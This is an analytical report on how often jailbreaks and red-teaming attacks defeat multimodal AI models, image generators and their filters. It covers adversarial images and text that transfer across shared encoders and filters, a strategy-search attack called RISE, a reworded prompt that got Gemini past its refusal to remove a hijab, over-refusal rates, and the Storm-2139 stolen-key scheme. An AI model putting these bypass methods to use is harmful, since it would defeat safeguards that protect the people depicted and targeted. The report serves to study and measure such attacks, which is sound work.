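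The image encoder was one shared weakness. Yang and colleagues altered a picture to exploit MiniGPT-4's encoder, then tried it on five other open-weight models. The average rate of harmful replies on those five rose from 14.5% without an attack to 53.5%. They call this a monoculture, by analogy with a crop in which one disease can kill every plant. But the effect varied widely, with the rate rising from 25% to 85% on mPLUG-Owl2 and only from 10% to 17.5% on Llama 3.2 Vision. The result is also hard to reconcile with the much weaker transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues found, though the two groups optimised their images for different things.

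Filters shared weaknesses too. Many of them are language models, and text that Yang and colleagues optimised to mislead two filters also misled others. Across seven filters, it succeeded on average 80% of the time on one set of harmful prompts and 69% on another. Results for individual filters again varied widely. Llama Guard 3 failed every time on one set and 5% of the time on the other, while OpenAI's moderation filter failed 20% and 50% of the time, respectively.

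A third shared weakness may come from how developers train models to refuse. If training combines helpfulness and safety in one score, a reply that is helpful but partly harmful can score higher than a refusal. Yang and colleagues tested this with three publicly available reward models, the programs that assign such scores during training. The partly harmful reply scored higher in 57.5% to 97.5% of comparisons, depending on the reward model and on which system had written the replies. Commercial developers may use different reward models, so this is only indirect evidence about their products.

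Filters still seem to help a good deal. An older text jailbreak worked on most of the open-weight models, which had no filters, and failed completely on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Yang and colleagues credit the commercial models' content filters, but they could not repeat the test with those filters off, so better safety training might explain some of the difference. The same jailbreak worked on two other commercial models, succeeding 77.5% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Pro and 97.5% of the time on Grok 2 Vision.

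The number of layers in the arithmetic above is therefore a poor guide to how safe a system is. If a company builds its chatbot and its monitor from the same underlying model or image encoder, some attacks will probably defeat both. An independent check would ideally use different components and training data.

### What filters achieve and what they cost

OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5 show that without its safeguards, the system would be far more dangerous for sexual images than for political ones. When OpenAI sent its main new model prompts meant to produce sexual images, only 10% led to a harmless picture. The safeguards blocked 89%, and about 0.5% led to a prohibited picture that the user would have received. With political prompts, 90% led to a harmless picture and the safeguards blocked only 9%.

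Across all categories, 1.09% of the prompts led to a prohibited picture that would have reached the user, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same test. OpenAI found this difference was not statistically significant. The highest rate, 2.9%, was for prompts about wrongdoing. Since OpenAI wrote the prompts to provoke violations, the rates don't measure how often ordinary use produces a prohibited picture.

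A filter could prevent every prohibited output by blocking all requests, so these results mean little without the share of acceptable requests that the system wrongly refuses, which researchers call over-refusal. OpenAI reports no such figure for Images 2.0 or 2.5, but it did in 2025 for its first GPT-4o image generator, using thousands of adversarial conversations from human testers. With filters alone, 4.5% of the conversations produced a prohibited output, and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could refuse as well, prohibited outputs fell to 2.9% but wrong refusals rose to 14.4%. Testers chose requests near the boundary of the rules, so most users would see far fewer wrong refusals.

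Even a small error rate affects many people on a large service. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If filters wrongly blocked one in a thousand acceptable requests, that would be roughly four million a week. These might include requests for medical illustrations, war photographs for history lessons or family holiday pictures.

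Better classifiers can reduce false flags without letting more harmful content through. In November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier for child sexual abuse material, which is free to approved organisations. The company estimated that, on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing one and find about the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to be abusive. People have to review the flags, and an innocent user can lose their account because of a false one.

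Early results from other companies vary. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal, one of the companies that tried the tool, confirmed 72% of the tool's highest-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Some of the other 28% may also have been correct, because the 72% counts only new material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

### Looser settings and open-weight models

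Filters that refuse harmless requests give developers a reason to turn them down. The service that businesses use to build OpenAI's image model into their own products has a moderation setting. *Why GPT Image 2 Production Safety Matters More Than Speed*, an advice article for developers, describes "auto" as the default and warns against relaxing the setting to reduce wrong refusals. It also recommends screening prompts with a separate moderation model before sending them to the image generator.

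A looser setting does not necessarily switch a layer off, but the figures for Images 2.0 suggest how many more prohibited pictures would get through if it did. With both checks, 27 of the 685 prohibited pictures got through. The image check alone would have let through 87, and the prompt check alone 156. Account monitoring may also get harder, because OpenAI might see requests from hundreds of people using a business's app as coming from a single customer. The business would then have to find and ban the person responsible for a harmful request.

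Whoever runs an open-weight model chooses its safeguards. A company that offers one on its website can add input and output filters, close accounts and use tools such as OpenAI's new classifier, but someone who runs the same model at home has, at most, the safety training that came with it. The eight open-weight models tested by Yang and colleagues had safety training but no filters, and human judges found that the older text jailbreak succeeded on 37.5% to 85% of attempts. Those figures understate the problem, because a determined user can remove the safety training and then needs no jailbreak.

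### Harmful edits that the rules do not clearly cover

Every layer described so far enforces a policy, so a harmful output that the policy allows can pass through all of them without any layer failing. For example, in a test the Guardian published on 1 October 2026, its reporter Johana Bhuiyan gave four assistants an AI-generated portrait of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. ChatGPT and Grok did so, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), but both refused to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a Catholic nun's habit. Claude, which does not edit images, replied that it would not make the change even if it could.

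ChatGPT and Grok complied with a plain request, but Gemini first refused to remove the hijab, citing the need for the person's consent. After the reporter reworded the request, Gemini produced a picture of the woman with her hair uncovered. Gemini therefore had some safeguard against this edit, but the new wording got round it.

ChatGPT said that removing a dress would expose the woman's body, while removing a hijab changes a head covering. Grok called the hijab edit a simple change of clothing and hair, then offered a milder alternative to removing the dress, such as underwear or a partial reveal, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026). A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of how its safeguards work, but these answers fit rules built around nudity. SmarterArticles argues that companies took their image rules largely from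 existing categories such as nonconsensual intimate imagery.

Such edits may still break a provider's rules. Google's generative AI policy bans harassment and violations of privacy in general terms, and a picture made to humiliate a Muslim woman could fall under either. But whether an edit is harassment depends on who the woman is, whether she agreed and what the user intends to do with the result, all of which are much harder for a filter to detect than bare skin.

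The people in the Guardian's portraits were not real, and a handful of requests cannot establish how the assistants would treat every photograph. But the harm has already occurred. On 5 September 2026, Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament from the National Rally party, posted a photograph of a real woman that had been altered to replace her hijab and long dress with uncovered hair, a sleeveless top and trousers. Nobody has established which program made it. Another member of parliament, Sabrina Sebaihi, filed a complaint with the Paris prosecutor, partly over the unauthorised alteration of the woman's image.

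A reliably enforced rule against removing religious clothing would have stopped the edits in the Guardian's test. It would also prevent a woman from removing a headscarf from her own portrait, because the system usually cannot determine whether the user is the person in the picture.

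## How often do attacks succeed in tests, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Researchers usually sum up a red-teaming test in one number, the attack success rate (ASR). It is the share of test attempts that a judge, either a person or a program, considers to have produced prohibited content:

$$ASR = \frac{\text{attempts judged successful}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

Published attack success rates for multimodal models range from zero to 100%. They vary partly because the models and attacks differ. Researchers also define an attempt differently, allow different numbers of tries and use judges of varying accuracy, so two teams could report very different rates for the same set of pictures.

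### What counts as an attempt

If a tester requests three pictures for each of 100 prompts, and ten of the prompts produce one prohibited picture each, the attack success rate (ASR) is 10% per prompt and 3.3% per picture. The rate per picture better reflects how often the safeguards fail, while the rate per prompt better reflects what a user who tries again will get. Because one prohibited picture makes a prompt count as successful, extra tries can raise the rate per prompt but never lower it.

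Real results show the same gap. In *RISE*, a study of attacks on image generators (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), one attack succeeded on 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%), but only 2.9% of the pictures from that run were violations.

A single test attempt can also include both a plain request and a jailbreak. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tested image generators on election disinformation, its researchers tried a plain prompt first and then a version edited to get round the safeguards. They recorded a failure if either prompt produced a realistic and misleading image. This is a reasonable way to test whether a tool can produce such images, but readers can't tell from the resulting rate how often a jailbreak was necessary.

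### Eight models and 82,256 human ratings

Human judges still have to decide how much harm makes an attack successful, and a two-phase study shows how much can depend on that decision. Twenty-six professional red-teamers wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half combined an image with text, and each of these had a text-only counterpart. The researchers sent the whole set to four models and later to a successor of each. People who did not know which model had written a reply rated its harmfulness from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), producing 82,256 ratings across the two phases.

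The study's attack success rate (ASR) closely matches the share of ratings above 1, so even a mildly harmful reply counts as a success. In the table below, the second column gives the share of ratings above 1, and the third gives the share of ratings of 4 or 5. The last two columns give the study's ASR for each kind of prompt.

| Model | Harmful at all | Very or extremely harmful | ASR, image and text | ASR, text only |
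|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 9% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 5% | 27% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 11% | 3% | 5% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 4% | 19% | 20% |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 38% | 61% | 63% |
| Pixtral Large | 55% | 29% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 20% | 47% | 31% |
| Qwen Omni | 34% | 18% | 35% | 33% |

Model families differ widely at either threshold. For Pixtral Large, from the French developer Mistral, 29% of ratings fell in the two worst categories, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

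The change from one generation to the next is harder to interpret. GPT-5 had a higher ASR in the study than GPT-4o, at 27% against 19%. But the share of seriously harmful ratings fell from 9% to 5%, so GPT-5 would have appeared safer under a stricter definition of success. Claude became slightly worse on both measures, and Pixtral and Qwen improved on both.

GPT-5 also gave far fewer generic refusals than GPT-4o. They accounted for 63% of the ratings of GPT-4o and only 0.4% of those of GPT-5, which mostly gave harmless answers instead. Raters can find more to object to in an answer than in a flat refusal, which may explain why mildly harmful ratings increased while serious ones fell. The researchers attribute Claude's low rates to frequent refusals, but their counts don't support this well. Generic refusals made up 13% of the ratings of Claude Sonnet 3.5 and less than 2% of those of Claude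 Sonnet 4.5. Perhaps Claude refused in wording that raters did not class as generic.

Some of the change may come from the raters, since 17 people rated the first phase and 12 the second. Raters disagreed most often about whether a reply was harmless or mildly harmful, the distinction that determines whether this ASR counts an attack as successful.

Across all eight models, text-only prompts succeeded slightly more often than prompts with images, at 35% against 31%. This seems to conflict with Zhang, Li and colleagues' finding that models refuse less when part of a request moves into an image, but that study compared images with plain typed requests, whereas the red-teamers' typed prompts already contained jailbreaks. Also, in 211 of the 363 prompts with images, the harmful part was still in the typed text, so the image did not hide it.

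The gap between text and images was largest for GPT-4o and had disappeared by GPT-5. The first-phase figures are somewhat uncertain because the study's main text and appendix report different numbers. The main text gives GPT-4o an ASR of 4% for text and 7% with images, whereas in the appendix the rate is higher for text. The table uses the appendix figures because they match each model's total.

### Newer models and older attacks

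All eight of those models have newer successors. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro*, tested a later group in January 2026. They gave each model safety scores out of 100, where a higher score is safer. These are the scores under attack:

| Model | Text attacks | Image-and-text attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54 | 97 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 46 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 75 |
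| Qwen3-VL | 33 | 79 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 31 | 59 |

Every model scored better against attacks that used images, but the text and image columns come from different sets of attacks, so the scores don't show that images are the safer channel. The two-phase study allows a closer comparison because it paired each image prompt with a typed version of the same request.

The image attacks may also have been easy for the best model, GPT-5.2, to resist. It scored 97 against them but only 92 on ordinary safety benchmarks with images, which contain no deliberate attack. Ma and colleagues used established jailbreaks, and developers can train models to resist jailbreaks that are widely known. A high score against known attacks is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle new ones. Later in 2026, Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported a 42% success rate against the newer GPT-5.6, using jailbreak images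 designed using the model's earlier responses.

The benchmark scores also combine different kinds of failure. One of the five text benchmarks consists of multiple-choice questions that test for social bias, and a wrong answer counts as unsafe. Models scored between 45% and 99% on it, so part of the difference in their overall safety scores has little to do with how readily they help with a crime. For three of the five benchmarks, Ma and colleagues used a Qwen model to remove the easier prompts before testing, which makes the scores harder to compare with those from other tests on the same benchmarks.

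Image generators did worse, with Google's Nano Banana Pro scoring 54 under attack and Seedream 4.5 scoring 20. In OpenAI's own tests of Images 2.5, only about 1% of prompts got a prohibited picture past the safeguards. The products, prompts and judges all differ, so these results can't be used to rank the companies.

### How wrong an automated judge can be

People can't check every output of a large test, so researchers mostly rely on programs to flag violations. They measure how well a program does this by its precision, the share of flagged outputs that really are violations, and its recall, the share of real violations that it flags.

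Kharlapenko and colleagues at the AI firm White Circle measured the precision and recall of judges of nudity in AI-generated pictures. Team members labelled about 1,300 pictures, covering nudity and other categories, as harmless, borderline or explicit, and counted only "explicit" as a violation. They compared these labels with the verdicts of programs from earlier studies and of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they had given detailed written criteria. Each cell shows precision, then recall.

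| Judge | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67%, 70% | 56%, 91% | 68%, 71% |
| InternVL2 | 35%, 79% | 29%, 95% | 33%, 95% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 25%, 11% | 28%, 77% | 63%, 57% |
| NudeNet | 67%, 8% | 17%, 5% | 71%, 24% |

InternVL2 found most of the violations, but around two-thirds of the pictures it flagged were not violations. NudeNet missed most violations in pictures from each of the three generators. Gemini was the best of the four overall, but at least a third of the pictures it flagged were not violations.

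False alarms matter most when real violations are rare. If 10 of 1,000 pictures are prohibited, a judge that catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the harmless pictures will flag about 59 in total, and only 9 of those will be violations. If 500 of the pictures were prohibited, about 95% of those the same judge flagged would be violations. A judge that works well on a poorly protected model can therefore produce mostly false alarms on a well-protected one.

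The human labels are not perfectly reliable either. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity, which they describe as moderate. It was lower for DALL·E 3 pictures in other categories, at 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hateful content. Whether red liquid is blood, for example, can depend on the objects around it. When people disagree this much, some of a program's apparent errors may be cases with no clear answer.

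Using a more capable model as the judge doesn't always solve the problem. Given 582 pictures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to judge or returned an error for 261, and GPT-4.1 refused 242. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave verdicts but found only 30% of the violations at the study's threshold.

### Earlier attacks, scored again

Several earlier papers had reported high success rates on DALL·E 3, OpenAI's 2023 image generator, including an ASR of 31% for a method called RPG-RT. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ran RPG-RT, it succeeded on 17 of 33 prompts (52%) as measured by NudeNet. Under the stricter criteria, applied using Gemini, only 3 of the 990 pictures (0.3%) counted as successes.

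Part of that drop comes from measuring the rate per picture instead of per prompt. The three pictures came from at most three prompts, so the stricter rate per prompt could be as high as 9%. That is still far below 52%, so the first judge was badly wrong, but the drop from 52% to 0.3% makes the error look larger than it was.

Unreliable scoring can also misdirect the attack itself. Many attack programs learn by trial and error, keeping whatever scores highly. If the score comes from an unreliable detector, the program learns to trigger the detector, whether or not the pictures break any rule. In one such run, the detector counted every attempt as a success, while Gemini with the stricter criteria found no violations.

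Bad judging explains only some of the low results. The reported success rates for three other methods, SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt, were 96% to 100% on image models that researchers can run themselves. Kharlapenko and colleagues got 92% to 100% when they repeated those tests. On DALL·E 3, all three methods scored zero with their original judges as well as with human reviewers, so the likely reason is that DALL·E 3 is much better protected.

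Developers may also have blocked prompts that worked when the earlier papers appeared. Some of the reruns were approximate because the original teams had not released their code or their best starting prompts. The new tests are good evidence that these methods, as far as outsiders can reproduce them, now achieve little on DALL·E 3, but some of the earlier figures may have been accurate when they were measured.

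### RISE's own results

Kharlapenko and colleagues argue that earlier attacks failed partly because they stayed close to prompts that people had written. Their method, RISE, searches for strategies, which are general instructions for writing prompts about many kinds of scenes. A language model with its safety mechanisms removed proposes a strategy and writes prompts that follow it. The image generator produces three pictures for each prompt, and Gemini scores them. RISE then revises the strategies that scored best and tries again. In a second stage, it uses only the best five strategies, without revising them. The team withheld the strategies and prompts it found.

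Searching over strategies seems to help. On a test system that the team ran itself, attacks succeeded for 3.7% of prompts, as judged by Gemini. The rate was 0.9% when the team used the same search to improve individual prompts instead.

The main results are for pictures of female nudity. A prompt counted as successful if at least one of its three pictures was a violation.

| Image generator | Stage | Flagged by Gemini | Confirmed by people |
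|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Search | 11.8% | 5.2% |
| DALL·E 3 | Best strategies | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Search | 10.3% | 5.7% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Best strategies | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | Search | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | Best strategies | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| Leonardo.ai | Search | 46.1% | 40.1% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 13%" is the 13.3% result for the oldest of its three main targets, after a search that had already used 2,500 pictures. The comparable figure for GPT-Image-2, at its default moderation setting, was 3.3%. The second stage used up to 1,500 pictures per generator, from at most 500 prompts, so chance could move the 13.3% by about three percentage points in either direction. The uncertainty is probably larger than that, because prompts that follow the same strategy tend to succeed or fail together.

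Nudity was also one of the harder categories to attack. Adjusted for false alarms, the attack's success rate was 31% for hateful content on GPT-Image-2 and 47% for self-injury on Nano Banana 2. Kharlapenko and colleagues don't use these categories to compare methods, because people agree less about what counts as a violation in them. But someone who knows only the 13% figure for nudity could easily underestimate how often the attack worked on other kinds of content.

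RISE used typed prompts to request new pictures. It did not test whether someone could upload a photograph of a real woman and get a nude version, so its results can't be used to estimate how often that kind of abuse would succeed.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

A reader who knows the judge's precision and recall can estimate the true rate of violations:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

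Multiplying the flagged rate by the judge's precision removes false alarms, and dividing by its recall adds back the violations it missed. Suppose a judge with a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.91 flags 10% of attempts. The correctly flagged violations are 10% × 0.56 = 5.6% of all attempts, and dividing by 0.91 gives a corrected rate of about 6%.

These are Gemini's figures for Nano Banana 2, so they can be checked against the RISE results. In the search stage, Gemini flagged 10.28% of prompts. Multiplying that rate by Gemini's precision predicts that people would confirm 5.8% of prompts, and they confirmed 5.7%. The full correction gives a slightly higher rate, 6.3%, because it also counts violations that Gemini failed to flag, which human reviewers would not have seen.

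The same method works less well for DALL·E 3. Gemini's precision was 67%, which predicts an ASR of 7.9% in the search stage, but people confirmed only 5.2%. Precision depends on how common real violations are, so a value measured on one set of pictures may not apply to another. Kharlapenko and colleagues also measured precision for single pictures, while their ASR counts prompts, and the judge has three chances per prompt to raise a false alarm.

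Correcting for recall can change the estimates even more. For the categories other than nudity, Kharlapenko and colleagues mostly multiplied the flagged rate by precision but did not divide it by recall. On Nano Banana 2, Gemini flagged 50.5% of self-injury prompts, and multiplying by its precision of 93% gives the adjusted rate of 47%. But its recall was only 58%, and dividing by that raises the estimate to 81%. That is probably too high, since a prompt that produces several violations gives Gemini several chances to detect one. The true rate may lie somewhere between 47% and 81%.

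### What happens when someone keeps trying

A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection against a person who can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each prompt has a 13% chance of success and the prompts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten prompts is 1 − 0.87<sup>10</sup>, or about 75%. The RISE figure covers three pictures per prompt, so ten prompts produce 30 pictures.

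Lower success rates slow attackers down, but a patient attacker can still succeed. At GPT-Image-2's 3.3% rate, ten independent prompts would give about a 28% chance of at least one success, and around 42 would give a 75% chance. At the 1.09% rate that OpenAI measured for Images 2.5 across several kinds of prohibited content, 100 independent prompts would give a 67% chance.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose that 13% of the scenes a user might request always get through and the other 87% never do. The overall success rate would still be 13%, but repeating a request for a blocked scene would never work. This matters because a success in any scene could count in RISE, while an abuser often wants one particular picture. But people also learn from failures and change their approach, which can make later attempts more likely to work.

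The formula also leaves out enforcement. A company that suspends an account after a few suspicious prompts limits *n*, even if it does nothing to reduce *p*. Tests that send thousands of requests through a developer service may not show how soon an ordinary user's account would be flagged. An open-weight model on a private computer has no such limit, and another attempt takes only computing time.

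### Testing the same products twice

Companies update their products often, so a success rate can go out of date within months. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tried to track such changes by testing election images in the spring of 2026 and again in October, shortly before the US midterm elections.

All six image generators in the spring test produced fake election material. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes examples such as a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, said in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that every tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items. The results show that all of the tools could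 fail, but calculating how often they did would require the number of requests and refusals.

In October, ChatGPT consistently responded to election-fraud prompts with cartoons, although it had sometimes made realistic fakes in the spring. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the order's text was garbled. Gemini's images were more realistic than before and no longer had a visible watermark, but they still carried an invisible one, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The other three generators had changed little.

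These results are less dramatic than the title of Ahmed and Doyle's (2026) account, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*. One company improved and two got worse. Of those two, only Meta AI is described as producing an image it had previously refused. Gemini's change makes a fake more convincing, which is a real problem, but does not show that Gemini became more willing to make one.

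A single changed answer may also be due to chance, because these systems can respond differently to the same prompt. If a generator complied with a request half the time in both months, it would refuse in April and comply in October one time in four, even if its safeguards had not changed. Repeating each prompt many times in both months would make the comparison much more reliable.

Results also depend on which version of a product is tested. In the spring, ChatGPT's fast mode removed a label marking a fake Homeland Security memo as fictional, while its slower, more deliberative mode refused to do so. Testing only one mode would have misrepresented ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI had eliminated this difference by October.

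It can also be hard to decide whether a tool has failed. When the Brennan Center's team asked Runway for an image of someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway drew the scene with ordinary mail instead. Gemini then added the ballots when asked. Judged on its own, Runway avoided the deceptive part of the request, but its picture supplied most of the final fake.

A separate test in October seems to contradict the good result for ChatGPT. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The Brennan Center's prompts concerned election fraud and the voting process, so OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards against fakes on those subjects but not against fakes about candidates.

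The results probably also depend on how each tester defines failure. OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5 found very few prohibited political pictures, but OpenAI was checking for breaches of its own policy, while NewsGuard was checking whether pictures conveyed a false claim. If the policy permits some misleading pictures of politicians, a picture could pass OpenAI's test and fail NewsGuard's.

### Why a success rate is not prevalence

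An ASR measures only the share of attempts that succeed, and in a test the researchers decide how many attempts to make and choose prompts to provoke failures. The two-phase study used professional red-teamers, and RISE used a program that kept searching for attacks that worked. Neither study's prompts are a sample of what ordinary users, or even ordinary abusers, ask for.

In actual use, the number of prohibited outputs depends on both the success rate and the number of attempts. An attack that works half the time produces 50 prohibited pictures if people try it 100 times. A safeguard that fails 1% of the time lets through 10,000 if people make a million attempts. A company could halve its attack success rate and still see more abuse if attempts more than doubled.

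Even a count of prohibited outputs would not show how much harm they did. EconoTimes points out that the Brennan Center's tests measure how image generators respond to prompts, not how many voters saw the material or whether it affected their choices. A fake may never leave its maker's computer, or it may circulate through a whole school.

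## Who has misused these systems in practice, and did they need a jailbreak?

Most recorded misuse of AI image, voice and video tools has needed no jailbreak, because the tools did what people asked. The best-documented exception is Storm-2139, a group that Microsoft accuses of selling stolen access to image generators. Even in that case, Microsoft describes users typing their requests rather than hiding them in pictures or sound.

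### The Storm-2139 case

In July 2024, Microsoft's AI incident team noticed that someone was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualised images of celebrities. An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request to prove that the customer may use the service. The team cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, according to an account Microsoft published in May 2025.

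Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia that December. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed the following February, names four defendants and places them in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The company alleges that the group stole keys from several customers, including businesses in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft doesn't know exactly how the group got all the keys, though it has said elsewhere that customers had left keys publicly exposed online.

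The defendants allegedly wrote two programs to exploit the keys. One gave users a simple screen for requesting pictures from DALL·E, the OpenAI image generator that Microsoft offers through its Azure cloud service. The other was a relay that passed each request to Microsoft with a stolen key and saved the resulting picture on a computer in Virginia. Users therefore didn't need to write any code. Microsoft also alleges that some members ran versions of the relay for other companies' AI services, and that one of them had what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

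Microsoft divides the group into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the pictures. Providers often offered several levels of service at different prices. The division is not neat, since the complaint describes the Iranian defendant as controlling the main program's code, while a chart Microsoft published at the same time shows him as a provider.

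It is also unclear how many people used the tools. The complaint lists seven users, and Microsoft alleges that four of them made intimate images of celebrities without consent. The other three allegedly gained access unlawfully but don't seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules, so perhaps they wanted free or cheap use of an expensive service. In its May 2025 account, Microsoft instead mentions ten users and accuses all of them of making prohibited images. Microsoft also received and published an anonymous email claiming that one relay had more than 3,500 users, but the sender was accusing other people and may have exaggerated.

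Microsoft alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images, many of them sexually explicit, misogynistic, violent or hateful, and that the targets included celebrities, women and people of colour. It traced the origin of many images through Content Credentials, a record its service attaches to each picture. But Microsoft kept the pictures and prompts out of its court filings and did not name the celebrities, to avoid harming them further. Outsiders therefore can't check how many of the pictures showed a real person, or how many required getting past a filter.

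If the allegations are true, some of Storm-2139's users accessed the service with stolen keys and also used jailbreaks to get past its content filters. But all the requests Microsoft describes were text, so the case is not evidence that criminals use the image, audio and video attacks that researchers have demonstrated.

The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, and Microsoft seized a website that the group relied on. It also won permission to start gathering evidence early, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. Judges grant such orders before a trial, so they don't prove the allegations.

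There is also no sign of a criminal conviction. Microsoft withheld the names of two suspects in the United States. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* attributes this to pending criminal investigations, but Microsoft had mentioned only potential investigations. By May 2025 the company was referring further suspects to the police. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* lists the company's operations up to June 2026, and for this case it mentions only the seizure of web domains. It also reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt after two operations against phishing groups, so Microsoft would probably have included an arrest in this case if it knew of one.

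### What news reports showed in 2023 and early 2024

One lawsuit can't show whether jailbreaks are common in misuse. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, found the cases through a manual search and a tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites. Two of them recorded the tactics in each case and, where the report made it clear, the goal.

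They separated tactics that exploit a system's ordinary capabilities, such as cloning a voice, from tactics that attack the system itself, such as jailbreaking it or corrupting its training data. Nearly nine in ten cases involved ordinary capabilities. The division is even sharper in their counts by goal. The table below adds up those counts. The total exceeds 191 because one case could involve several tactics.

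| Tactic | Times recorded | Of which research or testing |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting ordinary capabilities | 219 | 9 |
| Attacking the system | 30 | 28 |
| Jailbreaks, included in the row above | 4 | 4 |

All four jailbreaks thus came from people testing the systems. Of the two attacks outside research, one was a tool that lets artists spoil their pictures as training data, to deter companies from copying them without permission. The other was FreedomGPT, a chatbot offered without the usual restrictions by its makers. Neither involved someone tricking a company's model into making prohibited content. The two recorded uses of slightly altered inputs, the category that includes adversarial images and sounds, were also research.

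Impersonation was the most common tactic in the dataset, usually with cloned voices or fake video. In New Hampshire, callers used an imitation of President Biden's voice in an apparent attempt to keep people from voting. A finance worker sent $25 million to criminals after a video call with fake versions of several colleagues. Scammers may not need a jailbreak, because voice-cloning products are designed to copy voices, and a script in which a manager asks for a payment contains nothing that an ordinary content filter would recognise as harmful.

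Sexual images of adults appeared 22 times in the counts by goal. In 11 of these, the aim was money, mostly from selling explicit videos of celebrities or charging to "undress" people in photographs. In eight, it was harassment, including cases where classmates bullied schoolgirls.

"Nearly nine in ten" may not be the share of abuse that needs no jailbreak. The figure includes conduct that the tools' rules may well have allowed, such as filling online shops with machine-written books. Those cases needed no jailbreak, but they are weak evidence of how people obtain content that a company prohibits. A news story about a fake nude also may not explain how somebody made it. If the user got past a filter and the reporter never found out, the case would still have been counted as a use of ordinary capabilities.

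News coverage also favours some kinds of misuse. Marchal and colleagues point out that journalists prefer sensational stories, that covert attacks may never come to light and that companies may keep them private. They accept that the real number of attacks could be higher than the two they found. Microsoft discovered Storm-2139, for example, four months after the dataset ended, and the public heard of it only when the court unsealed the lawsuit in January 2025. If Microsoft had cancelled the keys and improved its filters without suing, there might have been no news report to count.

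The findings are also old. Most of the cases involved models that took typed prompts, and Marchal and colleagues attributed this partly to the early stage of the technology. They expected image and video prompts to bring new kinds of misuse. In their dataset, cross-modal jailbreaks hardly featured in the news in 2023, but few people then had access to a model that could be attacked that way, so the dataset can't be used to judge how common these attacks are in 2026.

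### Later incident studies

A larger study broadly supports the finding that people, rather than malfunctions, cause most of the reported harm. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 incidents from two public databases to which people submit cases for review. Most resulted from how someone used the system, and most harmed people other than the user. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds had found instead that the person harmed was usually the user. The difference makes sense for fake images and voices, because their targets may never have used the program that made them.

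Malicious use includes jailbreaking a model to make a prohibited picture, as well as misusing it without a jailbreak. Li and colleagues had separate labels for malicious use and for a failure of safety guardrails, and could give one incident both. The prevalence of malicious use therefore doesn't show how many of the incidents involved bypassing a guardrail. The guardrail label wouldn't show this either, since a guardrail can also fail when a system complies with a plain request.

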